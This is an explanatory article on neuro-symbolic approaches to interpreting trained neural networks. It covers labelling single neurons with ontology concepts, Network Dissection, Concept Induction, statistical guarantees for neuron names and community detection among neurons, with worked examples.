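# Neuro-symbolic AI and the recovery of symbol-like concepts from inside neural networks

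## What does neuro-symbolic AI mean for explaining a neural network?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic methods, which reason over explicit facts and rules. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as a family of methods that learn from data and reason logically together. Most researchers in the field build new systems that combine the two. Others start from an ordinary trained network and look inside it for parts that behave like symbols, such as a part that stands for "wheel" and could appear in a rule. If a network has such parts, a person might be able to read its decisions as a chain of reasons.

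### A small image classifier

For example, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) trained three networks on simple pictures of trains. The wagons vary in number, length and shape, and some contain circles or other geometric figures. Each network learned to recognize one type of train (A, B or C) from 25,000 images and was about 99% accurate on 10,000 new ones.

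A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up such a network. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Suppose a neuron receives 0.5 and 0.2, its weights are 2 and −1, and its constant is zero. The total is 0.8, which this function leaves unchanged, so the neuron's activation for this image is 0.8. The activation changes from image to image, but the weights stay fixed after training.

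A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side and pass their activations to the next set. In the early, convolutional layers of the train networks, each small filter slides across the picture and produces a map of activations, one for each position. Researchers often treat the filter as the unit in these layers. In the later, fully connected layers, every neuron receives every activation from the layer before. The network ends in a single output neuron, whose activation is its answer. The neurons in between are called "hidden", and nobody decides in advance what they should respond to. Training only adjusts the weights until the answers are right, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each hidden neuron responds to.

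Researchers can check which images activate a neuron strongly, but this shows only a correlation. Ablation tests whether the network relies on the neuron. The researcher switches the neuron off, for example by holding its activation at zero, and runs the same images again. If the network now fails on trains that carry circles but does as well as before on the rest, the neuron played some part in handling circles. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) recounts a well-known case from a network that generates pictures. Bau and colleagues removed the units that seemed to represent trees, and the network then produced scenes with fewer trees.

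### A rule and an ontology

Symbolic AI starts with symbols, which are discrete tokens that stand for something and that rules can combine with other tokens. For example, one rule is that if a train is a LongTrain and a FreightTrain, then it is a LongFreightTrain. A program can apply this rule without a picture of a train.

Rules of this kind can be gathered into an ontology, a structured vocabulary of classes and the relations between them, written so that a program can reason over it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wrote one for their trains. A few of its entries, in plain English:

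- A freight wagon is a wagon that contains figures other than circles.
- A freight train has at least two freight wagons.
- A long train has at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons of any length.
- A type B train is a passenger train or a long freight train.

Given that a train has three wagons and that two of them are freight wagons, a reasoning program will conclude that the train is long and a freight train, that it is therefore a long freight train, and that it belongs to type B. The program can also print those steps. But someone has to supply the facts about the wagons, because nothing in the ontology connects "wagon" to pixels.

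*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the Turing Award lecture by AI founders Newell and Simon (1976), calls a machine that computes this way a physical symbol system. Such a machine holds symbols, builds them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, change and destroy those expressions. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If a physical symbol system is necessary, then anyone who takes apart a generally intelligent system, including a neural network, will find a symbol system. Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false.

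They also require that symbols be able to designate anything at all and enter new expressions without limit. A neuron that responds to freight wagons at best stands for them. Whether networks also combine what they represent systematically is a separate, harder question.

### What the field joins, and how

The case for combining the two approaches is that each is weak where the other is strong. Symbolic reasoning is sound, but it breaks down when information is missing and can become intractable in open-ended settings. Networks cope well with noisy, partial data, but often cannot reason explicitly or show their reasons. The train networks, for example, tolerate missing pixels but give no justification for their outputs. The ontology can provide that justification, but it cannot process images.

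The idea dates back to 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts described networks of idealised neurons as a logical calculus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, credits Hinton with showing in 1986 that networks can learn representations spread over many units, with individual neurons encoding interpretable features. In the 1990s several groups recovered symbolic structure from trained networks. Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite-state automata, which are simple machines that step between a fixed set of states, and Towell and Shavlik's KBANN system put logical rules into a network and took revised rules out. A yearly workshop began in 2005 and has since grown into a conference. The call for papers for its twentieth edition, *CFP* (Passerini, 2026), gives the scope as the integration of neural networks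 and symbolic AI, with topics from physics-aware learning to the reasoning of large language models.

That usage is broad, and researchers have trouble defining the field's boundaries. The most familiar classification is by the computer scientist Henry Kautz. In one of his categories, a symbolic problem-solver calls on a network to recognise patterns. In another, a network converts pixels into a symbolic data structure, which a reasoner then processes. Other categories cover networks whose training or architecture is shaped by rules, and even ordinary language models, since their inputs and outputs are words. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) reviews these categories and concludes that the field has not adopted any single taxonomy. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey organised by task, reserves the term for networks joined to solvers, logical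 rules or similar symbolic components. On that stricter usage, a train classifier is not neuro-symbolic, though the classifier together with its ontology might be.

For explanation, the important distinction is between systems that have symbols from the start and attempts to recover symbols from a network after training. The *Call for Papers* for a 2026 special issue on explainability in the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* invites work on both models that are transparent by design and symbolic knowledge that faithfully captures what a trained network does.

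*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of a recent workshop that systems with built-in symbols are typically interpretable by design, provided the reasoning stays manageable and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. The second condition is easy to break. For example, a driving system with a rule to stop for pedestrians and for red lights may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. It will still stop every time, and its symbolic trace will look sensible. But the mistake becomes dangerous if the learned symbols are reused in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights. Marra and colleagues write that this kind of explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. Explaining that still requires looking inside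 the network.

Adding logic to neural networks has also made them only modestly more explainable so far, leaving much of the network as opaque as before. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) sorted 191 studies into five grades of explainability, based on how readable the decision and the link between network and logic were. They put 184 of the studies in the two lowest grades and judged the gains in explainability "less evident than imagined".

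*Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability* (Mileo, 2023) criticizes the community for concentrating on embedding reasoning into learning and neglecting to extract and check what a trained network encodes. Mileo proposes a cycle that starts with extracting knowledge from the network, and every later step depends on that extraction being right. Researchers validate the knowledge against what people know about the domain and use it to generate explanations for experts. The experts correct the extracted knowledge, and researchers use some of it to train a new network.

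### Why concepts, and three steps toward an explanation

Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should extract concepts from a network, because learning and reasoning need a shared form of representation. A network computes with activations, while a reasoner applies rules built from concepts such as LongTrain. If researchers can identify the concepts a network uses, a reasoner can take them as premises. A person or a reasoner can also alter a concept inside a network to fix an error, and designers can build chosen concepts into a network from the start.

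According to Lee and colleagues, the most ambitious kind of explanation, one that faithfully reflects the network's decision procedure, would need all the relevant concepts and the causal relations among them, and very little work comes close to that. Their survey also does not settle where in a network a concept is represented. Some methods look for it in a single neuron and others in the activations of a whole layer. Fong and Vedaldi found that a weighted combination of filters represented a concept better than any single filter did.

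The neuro-symbolic approach to explaining a trained network has three steps: finding units that respond consistently to something, naming them in a symbolic vocabulary, and relating the names so that one can reason with them. The train study did all three on a small scale.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite started from named concepts in an ontology. For each of eleven concepts, they trained a "mapping network", a tiny classifier that takes activations from the fully connected part of the main network and outputs whether the concept applies to the image. The mapping networks had between one and sixteen neurons. Each learned from 800 labelled images, and another 200 were used to choose the best version. The main networks had been trained only with labels for the type of train, not for these concepts. The concepts relevant to a network's own task were generally the easiest to recover from it. Having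 an open-roofed car, which is irrelevant to all three types, could not be recovered from any of the networks. Mapping networks also usually beat new image classifiers trained from scratch on the same concepts, especially when there were few labelled examples, so in that sense the activations were closer to the human concepts than the pixels were.

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) also treats an ontology as a vocabulary for network behaviour, but it starts with a single neuron. It uses Concept Induction to search background knowledge for a logical description of the inputs that activate that neuron. Mileo instead links neurons that activate together, then looks for communities in the resulting graph before anyone names them.

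The last step in the train study used an automated reasoner to search for a minimal set of ontology axioms that, together with the concepts the mapping networks detected in an image, entails the main network's answer. If the network classified a train as type B, the justification might be that the train is long, that it is a freight train, and that long freight trains belong to type B.

This result calls for caution because a mapping network shows only that information is present in the activations. Lee and colleagues warn that a separately trained classifier may pick up a correlation that the main network never uses. This probably happened in the train study, where LongTrain could be recovered from the type C network although it is irrelevant to type C, apparently because most type C trains in the data happened to be long. Ablation is the natural way to check whether the main network uses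 the information.

The other difficulty is that people wrote the ontology. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare choosing an ontology to choosing between Cartesian and polar coordinates. Both describe the same phenomenon, and probably neither matches what goes on in the head of the person using them. They say a meaningful and plausible account is "often enough". Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, are stricter. A rule extracted from an image classifier may state that a picture shows a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow and no sink. They caution that in many cases such a rule approximates the network's decision boundaries and does not show the computation behind them. The approximation may be enough for someone who wants a readable summary of familiar cases, but it is much weaker support for a prediction about an unusual one.

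### What counts as a concept

Barez and colleagues note that the literature uses the word "concept" inconsistently. A workable definition is that a concept is whatever a system uses to treat a range of inputs as the same in some respect. If a network responds similarly to freight wagons of every length and shape, and its output depends on that response, it has a concept of something close to "freight wagon". Information that is present in the activations but unused does not qualify. A category can be a concept even if people have no word for it.

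The categories a network learns often don't match human concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured the mismatch with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. The test concepts were simple ones, the letters of the alphabet as they occur at the start of words and word fragments. Across 936 pairings of an autoencoder with a letter, the learned category roughly matched the letter in only 5%. In 55%, it included nearly everything it should have but was 2.7 times too large. The autoencoders had learned something closer to "this letter near the start", a usable category that has no name of its own. Labelling it with the letter alone would be nearly right, and standard scores would not reveal the difference.

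Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, conclude from such differences that people will have to coin new words, both for machine concepts that humans need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. Relying on an ontology makes the problem worse, because it contains only the names that people have put into it. Whether a unit even seems to represent a jumble of unrelated things depends partly on which human concepts the researcher compares it with.

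## Can single neurons be given symbolic names?

The simplest way to look for symbols in a trained network is to find the word that best fits each neuron. Researchers have automated this search since 2017, and their programs can propose a name for almost any neuron. Far fewer names remain accurate when tested on new inputs, and those that do usually describe only part of what activates the neuron.

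### Matching neurons to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used Broden, a collection of images in which people had already marked what each region shows. The labels cover 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They ran the images through a classifier and recorded each convolutional filter's activation map. For each filter, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They then enlarged the maps to image size and compared the regions above the threshold with those marked for each concept.

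The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the images. Suppose a filter is above its threshold on 5,000 pixels, people have marked 8,000 pixels as "lamp", and 1,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the score is 1,000/12,000, or about 0.083.

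Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04, and name it after the concept with the highest score. The filter in the example could therefore be a lamp detector, although four fifths of its active area lies outside the lamps. If the overlap were only 500 pixels, its score would be exactly 0.04. Some mismatch is unavoidable because activation maps are much coarser than the marked outlines. Moving the cutoff changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank, so the method is safer for comparing networks than for interpreting a single neuron.

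For AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters looked at the image patches that most activated a filter and judged whether a name described them. Among filters that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of the names other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human-written ones.

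Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are easier to name than random mixtures of neurons, which correspond to other directions in the activation space. They replaced the 256 filters of one layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that preserves all the information, and the number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%. Concepts were clearly easier to find in single neurons than in arbitrary mixtures. But a network can classify just as well from the rotated layer, so good performance does not require neurons that people can name.

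Broden limits the available names, just as an ontology does. The method named one filter "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". Crosswalks consist of such lines, and the score cannot be used to distinguish the two descriptions if nobody has marked horizontal lines as a concept.

### From single words to formulas

A single word may also be too narrow to describe a neuron. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the same score but allowed the description to be a logical formula that joins labels with AND, OR and NOT. Trying every formula is infeasible in most settings (*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, 2025), so they used a beam search, which takes the ten best labels, extends each with further labels, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

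"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used logical formulas of labels to describe filters in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. Network Dissection had named one filter "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula of ten labels scored 0.17. It included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, so the filter evidently responds to most kinds of sports field. Across the layer, the average best score rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten.

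The rise in score to 0.099 is weak evidence by itself, since a search that allows longer formulas can hardly do worse, and this score still leaves most of the area unexplained. The formulas are more useful for seeing whether the things that activate a neuron belong together. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 filters by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things.

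The judgement is hard to automate. For 28 of the meaningful filters, the labels in the formula had no obvious connection to each other. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images showed that all three have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for vertical rails. Someone who read only the formula would probably have called that filter polysemantic.

Mu and Andreas also studied a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron was active when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". The better a formula described a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). A neuron that is easy to name may therefore be a crude shortcut. In the scene classifier,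 however, the network was more accurate when better-described neurons were active (a correlation of 0.31).

They then used the formulas to write sentences and edit images that changed the networks' answers in predictable ways, which is some evidence that the named neurons matter. But *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, criticises them for not validating how well grounded the rules are. The approach is also limited in practice because, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, Network Dissection and its extension to formulas both need images with marked regions, and the extension mainly suits convolutional filters.

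### Concept Induction

Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University takes its descriptions of neurons from an ontology, using a method called Concept Induction. The method was developed for the Semantic Web, a project to put machine-readable knowledge online. Given positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, it searches for a logical description that provably applies to every positive example and no negative one. If none exists, it returns the closest approximations.

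Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, used it on a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, street and skyscraper, with about 86% accuracy. They studied the 64 neurons of a fully connected layer near the output. For each neuron they did the following:

1. They ran 1,370 images from the ADE20K dataset through the network and noted the neuron's highest activation. Images that reached at least 80% of it became positive examples, and images at 20% or below became negative ones. They ignored the rest.
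2. They described each image by the objects that people had annotated in it, and linked the object names to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
3. A program called ECII searched for the class, or combination of classes, that best separated the positive from the negative examples.
4. They collected up to 200 Google Images results for that label and ran 80% of them through the network. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of these "target" images activated the neuron.
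5. With the remaining 20%, they tested whether target images activated the neuron more strongly than images collected for other labels.

The search in the third step maximises coverage, the share of all examples that a description sorts correctly. With 20 positive and 180 negative examples, a description that applies to 18 of the positives and 5 of the negatives has a coverage of (18 + 175)/200 = 0.965. High coverage is easy to get because negative examples greatly outnumber positive ones in this method. Even a description that applies to none of the images would reach 180/200 = 0.9. Every neuron's best label scored above 0.96. One of them, "paper towels, jar", scored 0.999, but none of 87 new images activated its neuron. The new images are therefore a better test of a label than coverage.

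One label that passed was "cross_walk", which ECII produced for neuron 1. Of 186 new crosswalk images, 165 (89%) activated the neuron, compared with 29% of images for other labels. On the 47 crosswalk images held back for the final test, the mean activation was 4.17, against 0.67 for the others. Some of the crosswalk images that didn't activate the neuron were computer-generated, and some of the other images that did activate it showed roads or bushes.

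Of the 64 neurons, 14 were not active on any image. Dalal and colleagues confirmed labels for 20 of the other 50, and 19 of those labels passed the final test, a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares how the activations of two groups rank. The label that failed was "building", because in that test 81% of building images activated its neuron, but so did 73% of other images.

The paper describes these rates in one place as activations above 80% of the maximum, but many of the same figures recur in another table as activations above zero, so "activates" probably means any activation. By that measure, the confirmed neurons respond to much besides what their labels name. In the final test, the share of non-target images that activated a confirmed neuron ranged from 15% for "open fireplace, coffee table" to 85% for "central reservation", the strip that divides a highway. For 13 of the 20 neurons,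 it was more than half. One can predict that the "central reservation" neuron will be active when an image shows a central reservation, but its activity is only weak evidence that an image shows one.

Dalal and colleagues compared Concept Induction with two other sources of labels, CLIP-Dissect and the language model GPT-4. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to choose labels from 20,000 common English words. For the GPT-4 labels, they gave the model the names of objects in the positive and negative images and asked what set the positive images apart.

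| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Distinct confirmed labels | Neurons that passed the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that Concept Induction performs best because it yields the most distinct labels. But GPT-4 named more neurons, and many of its labels, such as "Kitchen", "Bathroom" and "Living Room", are categories the network was trained to output. These may well be the better descriptions in a layer so close to the output.

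People also found GPT-4's explanations more accurate. In a separate experiment, 265 participants compared explanations of how two sets of images differ. They preferred GPT-4's to Concept Induction's 63% of the time, and they preferred explanations written by people to both. The stronger argument for Concept Induction is that a person can check the logical steps that lead from the annotations and the ontology to a label, whereas CLIP and GPT-4 are themselves opaque networks. An ontology can also supply specialist vocabulary, for example for medical images. However, Concept Induction requires someone to annotate the objects in the images first.

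### Other networks and another vocabulary

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the procedure with a different dataset, SUN2012, and a different network design. It confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 passed the final test. The method evidently works on more than one network, but nine of the ten scene categories were the same as before, so this was a fairly easy test of generality.

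The weaknesses carried over too. The share of non-target images that activated a confirmed neuron ranged from 23% to 78%. Six neurons shared the label "snowy_mountain", which is nearly the name of an output category. Another neuron was confirmed with the label "broccoli, cheese", although the network sorts rooms, streets and mountains. The neuron probably responds to something broader about kitchens or tables.

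Labels like these name objects, and an object has many visual properties. A neuron labelled "crosswalk" might respond to stripes, grey asphalt or the strong contrast between them. In their November 2026 study of agricultural image classifiers, Dalal and colleagues criticise their earlier work because object labels do not show which visual properties drive a neuron.

They therefore changed the vocabulary to one based on visual measurements. They cut small patches from the corners and centre of images and measured properties such as edges, texture and contrast. Most of the patches showed little of the crop or weed in question. They divided the range of each measurement into intervals and put these into an ontology. Concept Induction could then return a description such as "the response to this texture filter lies between 0.105 and 0.150".

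The test was also stricter. Among images kept out of the search, those that fit the description had to activate the neuron significantly more than those that did not, with a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. At that threshold, if there are no ties, an image that fits activates the neuron more than one that does not about two times out of three. Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a family of visual properties, 13,164 (27.4%) passed.

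The pass rate averaged 40% in the middle layers and 12% in the deepest. The design may explain part of this gap, because the researchers tested the two most successful families, edges and Gabor texture filters, only in middle layers. But they tested a third family, Tamura texture, at all three depths, and its rate fell from 55% to 34%. This agrees with Network Dissection, which found mostly colours and textures in early layers and more objects and parts in later ones. A vocabulary has to suit the layer, and a failure to find a name may only mean that the researcher used the wrong vocabulary. The more precise vocabulary is also somewhat less readable, since few people would recognise an interval of filter responses as a concept.

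### One neuron, several names

In the ADE20K study, each of the three methods gave neuron 3 a different name. Concept Induction called it "night_table", CLIP-Dissect called it "dresser" and GPT-4 called it "Bedroom". All three labels were confirmed, with 90% to 98% of target images activating the neuron, and passed the final test.

The tests cannot choose among the names "bedroom", "night table" and "dresser" because they compare each label with images of mostly unrelated things, such as roads and skyscrapers. Bedrooms contain night tables and dressers, so all three labels score well against images of roads. Separating them would require images of bedrooms without night tables, and of night tables in a shop. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) found that when a model that handles images and text saw contrasting examples while proposing names, a standard measure of the names' faithfulness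 rose by about 10% on average over the baseline.

A label can also miss causes of weaker activation. Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of activations, and Concept Induction ignores activations between 20% and 80% of the maximum. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) searches for a formula for any chosen range of activations, so a neuron can have different descriptions for its strong and weak responses.

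Dalal and colleagues recognise that neurons respond to things outside their labels, and try to attach an error margin to each label. For neuron 62, labelled "buffet", they found that 12.4% of images without a buffet pushed the activation above 20% of its maximum. They infer that when the neuron is this active, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases.

This does not follow, because it leaves out how rare buffets are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet and that the neuron responds to all 10. It would also respond to 12.4% of the other 990, or about 123 images, so more than nine out of ten detections would be wrong. The 12.4% figure also changed with the data. On 1,050 ADE20K images with improved annotations, 25.8% of the images without a buffet activated the neuron this much, about twice the supposed maximum.

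The wording of a label matters too. ECII's first choice for neuron 62 was "sideboard", but only 21% of sideboard images activated the neuron. "Buffet" can mean the same piece of furniture, and 84% of the images for that word activated it. However, an image search for "buffet" may well return tables of food, in which case the two searches tested different concepts. GPT-4's label, "Dining Room", did better than either, with 95% of its images activating the neuron.

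Neurons that respond to only one concept seem to be rare outside image classifiers as well. Knauer and Rodner used emergency department records to look for such neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026). They scored each neuron's selectivity from 0 to 1, where 1 means that its response stands out for only one diagnosis. Most neurons were not selective for any diagnosis, and the highest score was 0.73.

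### What can be guaranteed

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what guarantees a neuron-naming method can have. They treat naming a neuron as machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a human label that matches a neuron, whereas training searches for a network that matches a human label. This lets them apply statistical results about training to naming.

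They call a label faithful if it matches the neuron closely on all inputs of the relevant kind, and not only on the sample that the researcher happened to use. For a single label scored by IoU, the gap between the sample score and the true score is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of examples in the union. To cover a whole list of labels at once, one divides δ by the length of the list. The true score of the chosen label is then within twice this gap of the best label on the list.

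This bound is loose in the lamp example. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, a confidence of 95%, and a union of 12,000 pixels for every concept, the gap is √(ln(47,880)/24,000), or about 0.021, so the chosen label could score up to 0.042 below the best one. That is as large as the minimum score Network Dissection requires of a detector. The real uncertainty is greater, because the formula assumes independent examples and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

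Expanding the list of candidate names from 1,197 to two million, on the other hand, requires only about 1.7 times as many examples for the same guarantee. But the guarantee does not directly apply to Concept Induction as the Kansas State group uses it. ECII takes shortcuts and may miss the best-scoring label, and the examples are not a random sample because the method leaves out images with middling activations.

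Yan and colleagues propose resampling to address stability. They draw a new set of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and name the neuron again. After 100 rounds, they add names to a list, starting with the most frequent, until the listed names account for at least 95 of the rounds. This gives a short list of candidates instead of a single name. In their test on a standard image classifier, Network Dissection gave steadier and more concrete names than CLIP-Dissect, whose suggestions included "fostering" and "bibliographic".

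They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the short list contains the right name. The bound holds only if the right name was among the candidates and beats every other candidate by a clear margin. The vertical-rails filter would meet neither condition, because no correct label was available. The second condition probably fails for neuron 3, because its candidate names are closely related. The proof also treats the rounds as independent, although they all reuse the same images.

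Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray classifier that seems to represent lung opacity but actually responds to one hospital's markings on its films. If the two always occur together in the researcher's images, "lung opacity" will get a high score, and every round of resampling will return it. The guarantee will be correct for images of that kind but useless at another hospital. Even a close match is only a correlation, as Dalal and colleagues acknowledge of their agricultural results.

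### Several neurons with one name

Reading several neurons together removes some of the ambiguity. In the ADE20K study, four neurons responded to skyscrapers. The one that ECII had labelled most clearly was active for 99% of skyscraper images, but also for 55% of other images. All four were active together for 81% of skyscraper images and only 13% of others. Requiring more neurons to be active can only lower both figures, but here the figure for other images fell much further.

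Dalal and colleagues could not try every group, because 64 neurons form 2⁶⁴ possible groups. They tried only groups of neurons that already had related labels, so they would have missed any group whose neurons had no recognisable labels individually.

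## How are communities of neurons found, and how can one tell that they are real?

A concept may be spread over several neurons, like the four that responded to skyscrapers, and researchers can look for such groups without naming any neuron first. They treat neurons as the nodes of a graph, weight the edge between each pair by how closely the two are related, and run an algorithm that divides the graph into communities, which are groups whose members are more strongly linked to each other than to the rest of the graph. The search is feasible because it starts from pairs, and the 64 neurons in the ADE20K study form only 2,016 pairs.

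Community-detection algorithms return communities for almost any graph, including one with random edges. A researcher therefore has to know what the edges represent and check that the division is not just a product of chance or the algorithm's settings.

### What an edge measures

The most direct way to link neurons is by correlated activation. In a co-activation graph, which Horta and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2021, each node is a neuron. The researcher runs a set of inputs through the network, records each neuron's activation on each input, and computes the correlation for every pair of neurons. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

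In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) extended the method to networks that choose actions. They build a separate graph for each labelled set of inputs, look for communities in it, and rank neurons by PageRank, which scores a neuron highly if it correlates strongly with other high-scoring neurons. Comparing the graphs can show how the network behaves in, for example, critical and non-critical situations.

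The communities found depend heavily on the choice of inputs. A neuron that responds to beds and one that responds to night tables will correlate strongly across photographs of all kinds, because bedrooms contain both, but the correlation may disappear if the photographs show only bedrooms. A community in a graph built from photographs of all kinds could therefore mean that the network has a concept of a bedroom, or only that beds and night tables occur together in the data.

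Researchers in other fields know this problem well. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two genes that are active together only because both depend on temperature. Correlations also spread through intermediaries. If neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28, even if neither directly affects the other. A correlation graph will therefore contain some tight clusters for purely mathematical reasons. One remedy is partial correlation, which measures how strongly two neurons are still correlated after controlling for the others. Masuda and colleagues also warn against dropping every edge below a threshold, the most common way to simplify such graphs.

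Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, instead weight the edge between two neurons by how often they are active together. For each class of image, they select the neurons with the highest average activation. They then count the images of that class on which two selected neurons both exceed their own averages for the class. If this happens on 1,200 of 6,000 images, the class adds 0.2 to the edge's weight. Class labels are used both to choose the neurons and to count the images, so finding that the communities follow the classes would be less surprising than if the graph had been built without labels.

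A neuron can be very active without mattering to the output. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, therefore connect neurons that influence the same predictions. For each input, they estimate a neuron's influence as

| h × ∂ log p / ∂h |,

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the word or word fragment that the model considers most likely to come next. The second factor is the rate at which log p changes with the activation. If h is 2 and log p rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, the influence is 0.6. A neuron with an activation of 10 has no influence by this measure if small changes to it leave the prediction alone.

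Shilov and colleagues select the most influential neurons in each layer and count how often each pair is selected for the same input. A community in the resulting graph is a set of neurons that tend to affect the same predictions, which is more useful for explanation than a set of neurons that are only active together. The influence formula assumes that the prediction would keep changing at the same rate if a neuron's activation fell all the way to zero, which is only roughly true. The approximation is good enough to propose communities, which Shilov and colleagues then test by ablation.

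A researcher can also ignore the inputs and use the network's weights as edges. A community is then a set of neurons with strong connections to each other, whatever activates them. An ordinary fully connected network has no weights between neurons in the same layer, so two skyscraper neurons in the same layer could only join the same community through neurons in neighbouring layers.

Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between structural networks, based on anatomical connections, and functional networks, based on correlated activity. Masuda and colleagues explain that nobody expects the two to match one to one, because the same anatomy gives rise to many brain states. Likewise, a trained network's weights stay fixed while its activations change with every input, so communities found from weights can differ from those found from activations without either being wrong.

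### Correcting for frequently active neurons

A raw count of coincidences is biased towards neurons that are active often. Suppose that, in 10,000 inputs, one neuron is active 200 times and another 100 times. If they are unrelated, the expected number of inputs on which both are active is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. Suppose both are active on 20. Under a Poisson approximation, which suits counts of rare events, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, or about 1.41. The z-score, which is the surplus in standard deviations, is (20 − 2)/√2, or about 12.7.

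Suppose a second pair of neurons are active on 2,000 and 1,000 inputs, and are active together on 220. That count is eleven times the first pair's, but chance alone would give 200, so the z-score is only 1.4. If raw counts were used as edge weights, this pair would look far more closely related than the first.

Shilov and colleagues use such z-scores as edge weights. The correction can overstate the connection between neurons that are rarely active. If two neurons are active only 10 times each, the expected number of coincidences is 0.01, and a single coincidence gives a z-score of 9.9. A minimum count guards against this, and Shilov and colleagues require at least five coincidences.

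A z-score reflects both the strength of a relationship and the amount of evidence for it. With ten times as many inputs and the same proportions, the 12.7 in the first example would rise to about 40. Edge weights from datasets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

### Scoring a division

To compare ways of dividing a graph, one needs a score. The most popular is modularity, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004 in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It compares the edges inside communities with what chance would give. If all edges count equally, modularity is

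Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ],

where the sum runs over the communities. L is the number of edges in the whole graph and l is the number inside the community. A node's degree is the number of edges that end at it, and d is the total degree of the community's nodes. The first term is therefore the share of all edges that lie inside the community. The second is the share one would expect if the edges fell at random but every node kept its degree. For a graph with weighted edges, one adds up weights instead of counting edges.

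Take two triangles joined by one edge. There are seven edges. Each triangle has three edges inside it, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. If each triangle is a community, then

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25) ≈ 0.357.

If all six nodes form one group, every edge is inside it, but the same would be true by chance, so Q = 1 − 1 = 0. If every node is alone, no edges are inside any community and Q is about −0.17. Modularity is therefore highest for the two triangles, as it should be.

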